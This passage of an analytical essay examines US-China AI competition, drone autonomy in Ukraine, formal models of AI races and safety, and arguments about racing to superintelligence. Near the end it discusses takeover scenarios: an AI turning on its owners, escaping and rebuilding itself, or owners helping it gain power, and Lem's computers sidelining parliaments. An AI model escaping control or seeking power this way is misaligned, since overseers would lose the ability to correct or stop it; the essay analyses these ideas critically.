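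Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results that would have put V4 only about two months behind, although it conceded a lag of three to six months in its own technical paper. On one public programming test, V4 scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a similar test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Either DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public tests, or those tests had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from very good ones.

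Eight months also made a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4. On a task that V4 could solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed more than nine times in ten.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) prematurely suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 well below the newest models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind and probably six, and said that more progress now happens each month than before. By October the best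 open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag.

Chinese developers have typically matched a given American model in about seven months, but by then American developers have released a better one, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The military value of such a lead probably depends on the task. A model that is several months old may be adequate for summarising reports. But in cyber operations, the newest model may find a flaw that the previous one missed, and an attacker needs to find it only once.

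The gap in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will have 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated later in November, gives 1,475,000 for the American site, which would lower the ratio to 5.5 percent. Even Horinger's projected 2028 capacity is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

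Comparing two sites could mislead, since China may spread its chips across more sites. Z.ai has reportedly finished a far larger site using only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of less than two and a half to one. But a gigawatt supports less computing if the chips are less efficient. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The national gap is smaller than that, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, and in December 2025 the White House allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers.

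More computing power lets a country run more copies of a model at once as well as train better ones. With less computing power, a Chinese headquarters might have a model nearly as good as an American one but be able to give it to fewer staff. Extra computing power in data centres is less of an advantage on ships and at forward bases, where jamming may cut the link to a distant data centre and the software has to run on whatever computers are there.

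There is less public evidence of what China's armed forces have done with these models. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, from spring 2025, reports claims by Chinese military analysts that DeepSeek's models could already perform many military functions. These claims don't establish that units use the models or fight better with them. Open weights would make the models easier to field, because the armed forces couldn't lose access in a dispute over contract terms. But other countries' armies can download the same files, so the models themselves give China no exclusive advantage.

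It is also unclear which country moves civilian AI into military use faster. Dotterrer thinks China has the advantage because it designed its institutions for this purpose. Ding and Dafoe cite research that describes the links between China's military and civilian information technology sectors as weak, but it dates from 2013. If Dotterrer is right, China's smaller b could cancel much of the American lead in models.

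### When rivals copy the leader

A leader can influence what others build long after they have caught up. Britain was the only country with a dreadnought for about three years, but navies kept building big-gun battleships until the Second World War. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. The others then reorganised to do the same.

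Copying is understandable for a force that has not fought recently and has little evidence of its own about what works, but it can still be the wrong choice. Horowitz cites research by Theo Farrell on the Irish Army after independence, which found that armed forces often imitate the form of stronger ones even when doing so does not serve their interests. Copying can also fail, as it did when the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare.

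AI developers copy each other too. Dotterrer says DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, recombined techniques from Western research. Some companies also use distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of a better one. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 was partly made this way, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at cyberattacks. A distilled model would learn most about the subjects its developers had collected answers on, and could learn the better model's mistakes as well as its skills.

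Followers sometimes choose another route, as Canada did with heavy-water reactors and Japan with simpler machine tools. They seem most likely to do so when they cannot afford the leader's design or lack something it needs. Germany spent years copying the dreadnought without catching up with Britain, then relied on submarines, which threatened Britain's food supply far more than German battleships had. Britain's response depended heavily on intercepting German radio signals, where its electrical industry gave it an advantage.

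China's AI companies have also partly taken their own route. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the two countries' AI strategies as divergent, with China relying on open models to reinforce its strength in industry. In chips, the divergence is mostly involuntary. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. American export controls slow these developers down, but they also send some of Nvidia's would-be customers to Huawei, which can use their complaints to improve its software.

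## The pressure to let weapons act on their own

Armed forces copy each other fastest during a war. Ukraine and Russia have spent years taking apart each other's drones, and both now want drones that need less from their pilots. Some analysts fear that competition like this will lead to self-directed weapons even if no government sets out to build them. The argument has five premises:

1. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which favours drones that can finish an attack unaided.
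2. The side that decides faster wins more engagements.
3. One operator can run more machines if each needs less attention.
4. When one side gains from any of this, the other must follow.
5. Each step is hard to undo, because armed forces have by then cut their operators, training and numbers to match.

Jamming, the speed of combat and a shortage of people give a force reasons to automate its weapons, and its enemies then automate to compete. But little would lock either side in unless it also cut its human operators, because a force that kept them could hand control back to them.

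### Finishing an attack under jamming

Jamming, hills and distance can all break the link between a small attack drone and its pilot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the need for a constant link as the shared weakness of today's drones, which fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine.

One remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and software on the drone steers it the rest of the way, even if the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that this raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Crews can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent,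 since a crew that succeeds 12 percent of the time needs about eight drones on average for one hit, and a crew that succeeds 75 percent of the time needs 1.3.

The gain is probably smaller for the best pilots, who already succeed on 30 to 50 percent of missions without help. The figures are also estimates by soldiers and by companies that sell the software, not results from a controlled trial. Manufacturers told CSIS that one widely used system could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against a vehicle on uneven ground. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

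Another remedy is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable gives off no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control until impact. It also makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). Ukrainian units evidently accept these drawbacks. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that cable drones now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jamming therefore favours any drone that can work without radio, including one whose pilot makes every decision.

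However, countermeasures to cable drones were already in development according to War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College, and Russian cable drones typically reach only 10 to 25 kilometres, too short a range for Ukraine's long-range strikes. One of Ukraine's long-range drones, the Lyutyi, can fly parts of its route by itself to targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, but a person mostly steers the final approach, which is the part that terminal guidance automates. Ukrainian forces seem to automate whichever part of the flight is most difficult.

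With terminal guidance, a drone steers itself to a target that a person has already chosen. The argument succeeds only if armies also let drones choose whom to attack. A developer of drones for the National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides already had this capability but did not use it widely. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. If the report is true, Ukraine took this step more than two years ago, and mass use did not quickly follow. In September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), AI still could not fully replace the operator.

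### Speed and manpower

The evidence on speed is less exact than the evidence on hit rates. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that AI has helped Ukraine mainly by shortening the time between seeing something and deciding how to respond. Software sorts through drone video and satellite pictures for commanders, while people still decide whether to kill. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, goes further and describes a battle "fought at machine speed". Both descriptions could be right if most of the speed comes from finding targets and passing on information.

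Automating that work may nevertheless create pressure to remove the human decision. Suppose an army takes ten minutes to find a target, identify it, choose a weapon and strike, including 20 seconds for an officer's approval. Skipping the approval would save about 3 percent of the time. If software then cuts everything else to 20 seconds, skipping the approval would save half the time.

Sometimes a person cannot react fast enough. Video from a small drone can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. This delay is a good reason to let software steer the drone, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target, since the pilot can usually do that earlier. Faster strikes have not broken the stalemate in Ukraine either. Each side can now see and hit the other's troops whenever they gather for an assault, which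 helps keep the front where it is.

Manpower matters more to Ukraine than to most countries because Russia has far more soldiers. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines remotely, so the attack kept soldiers out of danger but didn't necessarily require fewer of them.

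Reliable figures for how many drones one operator can run are scarce. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones attack in groups of three to eight, but the number of pilots cannot be inferred from the size of the group. A high ratio of drones to operators is difficult because several drones may need attention at once. If a drone needs its operator for a quarter of its flight, one person could in principle run four. But if those moments come at random, two or more drones will need the operator at the same time about 26 percent of the time. The operator must then neglect one drone or let it act alone.

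Ukraine can save a lot of labour without going that far. If terminal guidance cuts flights per hit from eight to 1.3, one pilot does the work of about six while still flying one drone at a time. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them another reason to want terminal guidance.

### Scharre on arms races and speed

Russia and Ukraine adopt each other's military technology. Ukraine tried drones controlled by cable in 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity. Russia saw the technology and raised production from November 2024, and the drones have since spread through Ukraine's National Guard.

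But an army can respond to a new weapon without copying it. When some drones began to be controlled by cable, which made jammers useless against them, soldiers relied more on guns, physical barriers and small drones that intercept other drones. They could defend against self-directed drones in the same way. Some of those defences might need to act on their own, since an attacking drone can arrive within seconds, but building a device that fires only at incoming drones is a much smaller step than building a weapon that seeks out people.

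Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that competition in military AI is dangerous even though it is not an arms race. He takes his definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5 percent a year, Wallace observed, but in an arms race two or more rivals drive each other to raise it by over 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 25. American spending on AI research for defence was about 5 billion dollars in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In October 2025 Scharre still put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

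The Pentagon's 2027 request includes 54.6 billion dollars for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about 225 million. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* points out that this is more than the 52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts the total for drones and defences against them at about 74 billion.

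Even this is not clearly an arms race by Wallace's standard. An extra 54 billion dollars would add just under 8 percent to a budget of 700 billion, and less to the Pentagon's current budget, which is larger. Congress can also cut the request, and some of the money will presumably buy drones that people steer. The definition also requires a rival whose spending is rising for the same reason. Still, Scharre's argument that the sums are too small to matter is now much weaker.

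Scharre's main worry is an "arms race in speed", which does not depend on how much anyone spends. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions than people but made them faster. In such a race, each side automates to keep up, neither gains a lasting advantage, and both lose some control over how a war escalates or ends. Scharre compares this to automated share trading, where programs reacting to each other within milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. War has no equivalent of the stock exchange, which can halt trading when that happens.

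Scharre also expects armed forces in a hurry to skimp on testing. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, killed 30 service members. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests on an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste leads to skipped tests, but not that foreign competition causes the haste. Slow procurement does not protect against such haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

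Talk of a race could be enough to cause such haste, even if rivals are moving slowly. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), a summary of another article by Scharre, warns that countries that believe they are in a race will rush to deploy unsafe AI.

### Can armed forces go back?

Suppose a force needs 1,000 drones in the air at once. With one operator for each drone, it needs 1,000 operators. If better software lets each operator run four, it needs only 250, and the finance ministry will probably want to cut the other 750 positions. If it does, and the enemy then learns to fool the software in the middle of a war, the force can return to manual control, but it will have to fight with only 250 drones in the air until it has trained more operators.

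The force would also have lost skills. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying one by hand takes many hours of practice. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that drone teams' training cannot be shortened. Both can be right if CSIS is describing the training crews need when the software works, and Kostiuk and colleagues the training they need when it doesn't. An army that taught only the short course would be slow to rebuild the longer one.

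So far there is little sign that anyone has made these cuts. Ukrainian drone schools teach both manual and AI-assisted flying. Demand for drones is also growing too fast for automation to make many pilots redundant. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine's monthly drone use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025, although the 2024 figure looks low, since Ukraine built nearly two million drones that year.

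The United States is making organisational changes that may be harder to reverse. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials setting up the command want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They told their staff to give the services instructions on new robotics career fields by 4 December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation.

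Each military service will set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army's vice chief of staff has orders to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Scanlon's *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

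Once officers have built careers in these commands, they will have reasons to defend them. But despite its name, the Autonomous Warfare Command has a mission to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that people fly by remote control. The new career fields could even preserve manual skills. The one-year timetable is a more immediate concern, since deadlines like this lead programmes to skip tests.

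### Forty years of automatic ship defences

The strongest evidence against a steady shift towards self-directed weapons comes from ship defences. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, since 1980. Aegis, which links a warship's radars to its longer-range missiles, followed in 1983. Once the crew switches on either system's automatic mode, it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further approval.

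The case for automation was very strong here because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and several may arrive from different directions. Yet in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that forces had not widely used such automatic modes in conflicts. Similar systems now protect bases and vehicles, but their job is still much the same, stopping rockets and missiles at short range, and navies did not go on to let their ships choose targets for attack.

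Part of the reason is that few friendly or civilian objects fly straight at a warship at close to the speed of sound, and the crew can turn the automatic mode off when the danger has passed. Even so, in 2003 Patriot missile batteries, which also have an automatic mode, mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq.

Ship defences show that an armed force can come to depend on automation in one task without extending it to the next. Automation in that one task is still hard to undo, because no navy could go back to aiming its guns by hand and expect to stop a modern missile.

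Drones may not follow the same course, for two reasons. First, for most of those forty years, software could not reliably tell a tank from a tractor, so navies and armies may have had no choice but to hold back. Second, ships carry large crews for other purposes, so people who could switch off automatic fire were still aboard, whereas one of the main attractions of drones is that they save operators. The comparison is therefore most reassuring for defences against drones and missiles, and least reassuring for weapons that search for people or vehicles over a wide area.

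### Distrust and human judgement

Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers generally want a person to remain in control, although official policy does not require it, because they know that AI sometimes makes mistakes. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill the commander's own troops. This concern will weaken as the software improves, so it may delay self-directed weapons without preventing them. Scharre expects people to lose control of the pace of battle only after several decades, if at all.

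Human judgement may also be an advantage in situations without precedent. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack because he thought a real one would involve far more missiles. Software trained on past examples would have had trouble with that decision, because there were no surprise nuclear attacks to learn from.

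People also make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, but the ship's system had recorded it climbing, and they might have done better to trust the system. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe the opposite danger, that people tend to accept whatever a computer recommends. An officer who approves every recommendation delays the decision without adding any judgement.

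Human judgement therefore matters most in rare decisions where a mistake would be disastrous, such as whether an attack has begun. Erskine and Miller worry that drones or submarines that defend themselves automatically could start a conflict nobody intended. A person adds less in the last seconds of a drone's flight towards a truck that a pilot has already identified. The choice of which truck, building or soldier to attack falls between these two cases. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys such as inflatable tanks, which can fool people as well as software. But a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running the same program, while different pilots make different mistakes.

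### Path dependence or repeated choice?

So far, the move towards self-directed weapons looks more like repeated rational choice than path dependence, because the order of events seems to have mattered little. Jamming, delayed video and a shortage of pilots would push any army towards terminal guidance, whichever side had it first. Early automation makes later automation more attractive, as the officer's 20 seconds shows. But as with the identical buyers in Arthur's table, increasing returns alone do not make the process path dependent.

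Armies also still change course when they find something better. Ukraine's National Guard turned to cables, which keep the pilot in control, instead of waiting for AI guidance to improve. If Ukraine had managed to mass-produce cable drones when it first tried them in 2022, its companies would have had less reason to develop terminal guidance so early. But this might only have delayed the technology by a few years, since cables cannot reach the most distant targets.

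Two armies can each choose rationally and both end up worse off. Each may be right to automate, given what its enemy is doing, even if both would prefer a slower war that people could control. Neither would then gain by holding back alone, even if retraining its pilots were cheap.

Path dependence would be a better description if armed forces began to base their staffing on the software. The Autonomous Warfare Command will have to decide how many people to train for each machine, and how many of them should be able to fly it by hand. If it trains one operator for every four drones and teaches only the automatic mode, it will have made the cuts to staffing and manual training that the argument for path dependence relies on.

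## How a narrow lead could speed the pursuit of general AI

Success with narrow military systems might bring general AI sooner, especially if two countries are close rivals, even though a self-steering drone is itself a long way from general AI. If a country wins battles with targeting software or self-steering drones, governments may conclude that AI decides wars and back more general models, expecting the next gains to come from them. If neither side is far enough ahead to feel safe, both may take fewer precautions. The country that builds general AI first is then likely to be one that gave its AI systems a lot of freedom, because waiting for human approval takes time.

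### From drones to general AI

Governments have drawn lessons from the war in Ukraine, mostly about drones. A general who has seen drones stop tanks will want more drones, but not necessarily general AI. The belief that AI decides wars is also older than the evidence from Ukraine. In 2017, more than four years before Russia's full-scale invasion, Vladimir Putin said that whoever created AI first would rule the world, as Turchin and Denkenberger recall in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*.

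In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) said that this view had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. Most policymakers simply wanted to stay ahead of China in technology. Success with drones may since have helped persuade politicians to pursue general AI, but civilian chatbots have probably done more.

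Whether more general models bring the next military gains depends on the task. In a headquarters, one language model does many jobs, so improving the model helps with all of them. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects such models to keep improving quickly. His essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) relies on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that large networks with enough data and computing power have repeatedly beaten programs built on experts' knowledge. But the ability to draft a plan would not help a small drone hit a truck. General models therefore matter most for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and much less for the weapons that have impressed governments so far.

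### A model of a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model of how competition affects caution. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

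A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is what the gamble is worth. If the rival holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival values that outcome at 1 − e. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e). The rival will undercut the leader if

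s − Δ > s(1 − e),

which is to say if s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more. If it takes more care than that, the rival cuts its own precautions and overtakes. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

The table works this out for an enmity of 0.5.

| | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (Δ) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
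| Leader's safety (Δ/e) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |
| Value to the rival of winning | just under 0.1 | just under 0.4 |
| Value to the rival of holding back | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the team with the narrow lead chose a safety level of 0.3, the rival could win with anything below 0.2. That gamble would be worth nearly 0.2, compared with 0.15 for holding back, so the rival would take it. A narrow lead is therefore more dangerous than a wide one, and when the teams are tied, neither takes any precautions. Halving enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead.

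In this model, a narrow lead also brings the AI sooner. A lead of 1 equals the delay that taking every safety precaution would cause. If that delay is twelve months, the wide lead is nearly five months and the narrow one about five weeks. The leader with the wide lead skips a fifth of the precautions and saves about two and a half months. The leader with the narrow lead skips four fifths and saves more than nine and a half months, so it finishes about seven months earlier.

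The same conversion shows that the length of a lead isn't enough to tell whether it is narrow. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If complete safety would take a year, that is a lead of 0.58, enough for full precautions at an enmity of 0.5. If it would take three years, the lead is only 0.19, and the chance of disaster is 61 percent. Nobody has measured how long complete safety would take, or the enmity between governments, but the calculation suggests that faster methods of testing and control would help as much as a longer lead.

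### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know different amounts about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Capability mostly determines who wins when µ is large, but a team can gain more by cutting precautions when µ is small. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

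| What each team knows | Skill matters more (µ = 2, e = 1) | Cutting precautions matters more (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. If such a team trims its precautions slightly, the winner usually stays the same. With n teams, a small cut ε raises the team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). A team that knows it is just behind is much more tempted to cut precautions, because it can work out exactly which cut would put it ahead.

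More information does not always raise the risk. In the second column, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which presents a later model, also finds effects in both directions. Countries that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover a narrow one have reason to compete harder.

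If everyone's capability is known, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the table rises to 67 percent. In an extreme example from Turchin and Denkenberger, 1,000 teams are due to succeed at random times within a year, and the first two finish about eight hours apart. With ten teams, the average gap would be about a month.

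Rivals have only part of the information they need to judge how close a race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which firms can observe a rival's internal AI only after a delay. Governments that watch only public releases may therefore think a race is closer than it is, or that they are safely ahead when they are not.

This ignorance has its own dangers. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage's essay, argues that the most dangerous period is a long, uncertain one before general AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. She is worried about war caused by misjudgment, while the model by Armstrong's team covers only accidents. Two governments that know they are level have more reason to skimp on safety, but each is less likely to start a war in the mistaken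 belief that the other is about to win.

### How far to trust the model

Armstrong's model has a single finish line, and each team chooses its precautions once. Real developers release many models and can change their minds after a scare. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds. A team can be careful in some rounds and careless in others, and its risk of a setback grows with the number of careless rounds. The setback falls on the careless team, whereas the disaster in Armstrong's model hurts everyone. A government has more reason to be careful if it expects to suffer for its own carelessness.

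The model also treats capability as fixed, so a team that falls behind can't hire more people or buy more chips, and this leaves out the most obvious way competition speeds up research. In the model, precautions make the AI safer but can only hurt a team's chance of winning. In practice, some precautions help a developer compete, since officers will not rely on a system that often makes mistakes, and a company that tests properly may win the contract.

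Everyone in the model agrees on how safe each choice is, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that in reality even developers who try to be responsible are likely to disagree about this. A developer who underestimates the danger may then cut precautions without meaning to take a large risk. The paper also warns that officials might accept a more than ten percent risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

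The weaker side will not always gamble on a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if two countries are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one uses such a technology only if it catches up. This supports the idea that close races are the dangerous ones, but it also means that a country some way behind may be less of a threat than the leader thinks.

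Commercial AI offers some evidence that competition weakens caution. Brundage reports that outside testing of new models now takes a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. Brundage acknowledges that some of the faster testing came from better procedures, but he argues that if this were the full explanation, companies would have fixed more known faults before release. Because these companies were competing for customers, the evidence does not show that military rivalry has the same effect.

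### Lem's computers and owners who want power

The last step in the argument is that the winner will be someone who lets AI act freely. Turchin and Denkenberger reach a version of this by comparing two routes to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). An AI could turn on its owners and then improve itself, or it could have people's help throughout. An AI that rebels early has to escape and rebuild itself at the same time, and it makes enemies of the people best placed to switch it off, while one that cooperates can get help when it breaks down.

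They conclude that projects in which the AI and its owners work together will outpace the rest. They think the fastest of these will belong to owners who want power, because such owners will help the AI gain influence in the outside world instead of using it for "exotic math problems". They expect these owners to be military or to think like soldiers.

Turchin and Denkenberger find an early form of the idea in *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. One of its characters predicts that the nuclear arms race will reach a limit, after which only the commanders' brains are left to improve. Since nobody can improve a human brain, each side builds a strategic computer. A computer that looks ten moves ahead always beats one that looks eight or nine, so both sides keep enlarging theirs, which is also the first thing each computer demands. The computers need more and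 more data about society, and begin to request loans and changes in steel production. If a parliament stops to debate a loan, the enemy may take the lead, so parliaments lose their say. The two computers end up playing an eternal game with the human race as pawns.

Lem saw early on that people might give up control through a series of sensible-looking decisions. But his story depends on war resembling chess, where both players see the whole board and looking further ahead reliably helps. In war, each side hides its forces, and looking eleven moves ahead helps little if the data about the first move is wrong. Lem's computers also depend on public loans, so parliaments have influence to give up. Today private companies raise most of the money, so a parliament could lose that influence without voting to give it up.

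Turchin and Denkenberger's argument is weakest in its step from cooperation to power. They show, at most, that an AI working with its owners has an advantage over one fighting them. A civilian company whose AI writes good software has the same advantage, and its sales pay for more computers. It also makes fewer enemies, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger themselves say that an open attempt to take over the world might provoke cyberattacks or even nuclear strikes. They offer no data comparing military and civilian projects, and they acknowledge that companies lead the race.

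Their argument is also little help in predicting how much freedom the winner would give its AI, since people who help at every stage are still involved. Lem's parliament lost its say because debate took time. That is a better reason to expect less supervision, and the same time pressure applies to weapons.

### Is racing self-defeating?

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and claim that these assumptions make racing a mistake.

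If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, then China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely, because it would need enormous data centres and spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project. Or the rivals might think they can win, but this requires a very close race, which leaves no spare time for safety.

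They also argue that the advantage could be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But sudden progress would also make AI hardest to control, and a system able to defeat every army would endanger its owners too. If the owners did keep control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power inside their own country, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States, which it was meant to protect.

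Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A government should hold back if p is above one in nine, so it can do so even with considerable doubt about whether the rival will. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, p must be above one half. If it rises above 10, racing is better whatever the rival does.

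Whether a government races then depends on how dangerous it thinks winning would be. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, they will race. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also weighs the advantage of winning against the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence. It assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from racing, and finds that self-interest alone could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

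Inspectors might find it hard to give that assurance. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and, until it succeeded, largely separate from the rest of the economy. But companies already build their most advanced models to sell to the public, in the same data centres that an inspector would have to check. Katzke and Futerman rely on earlier research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who say in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are so alike and so entangled that inspection would expose too many secrets.

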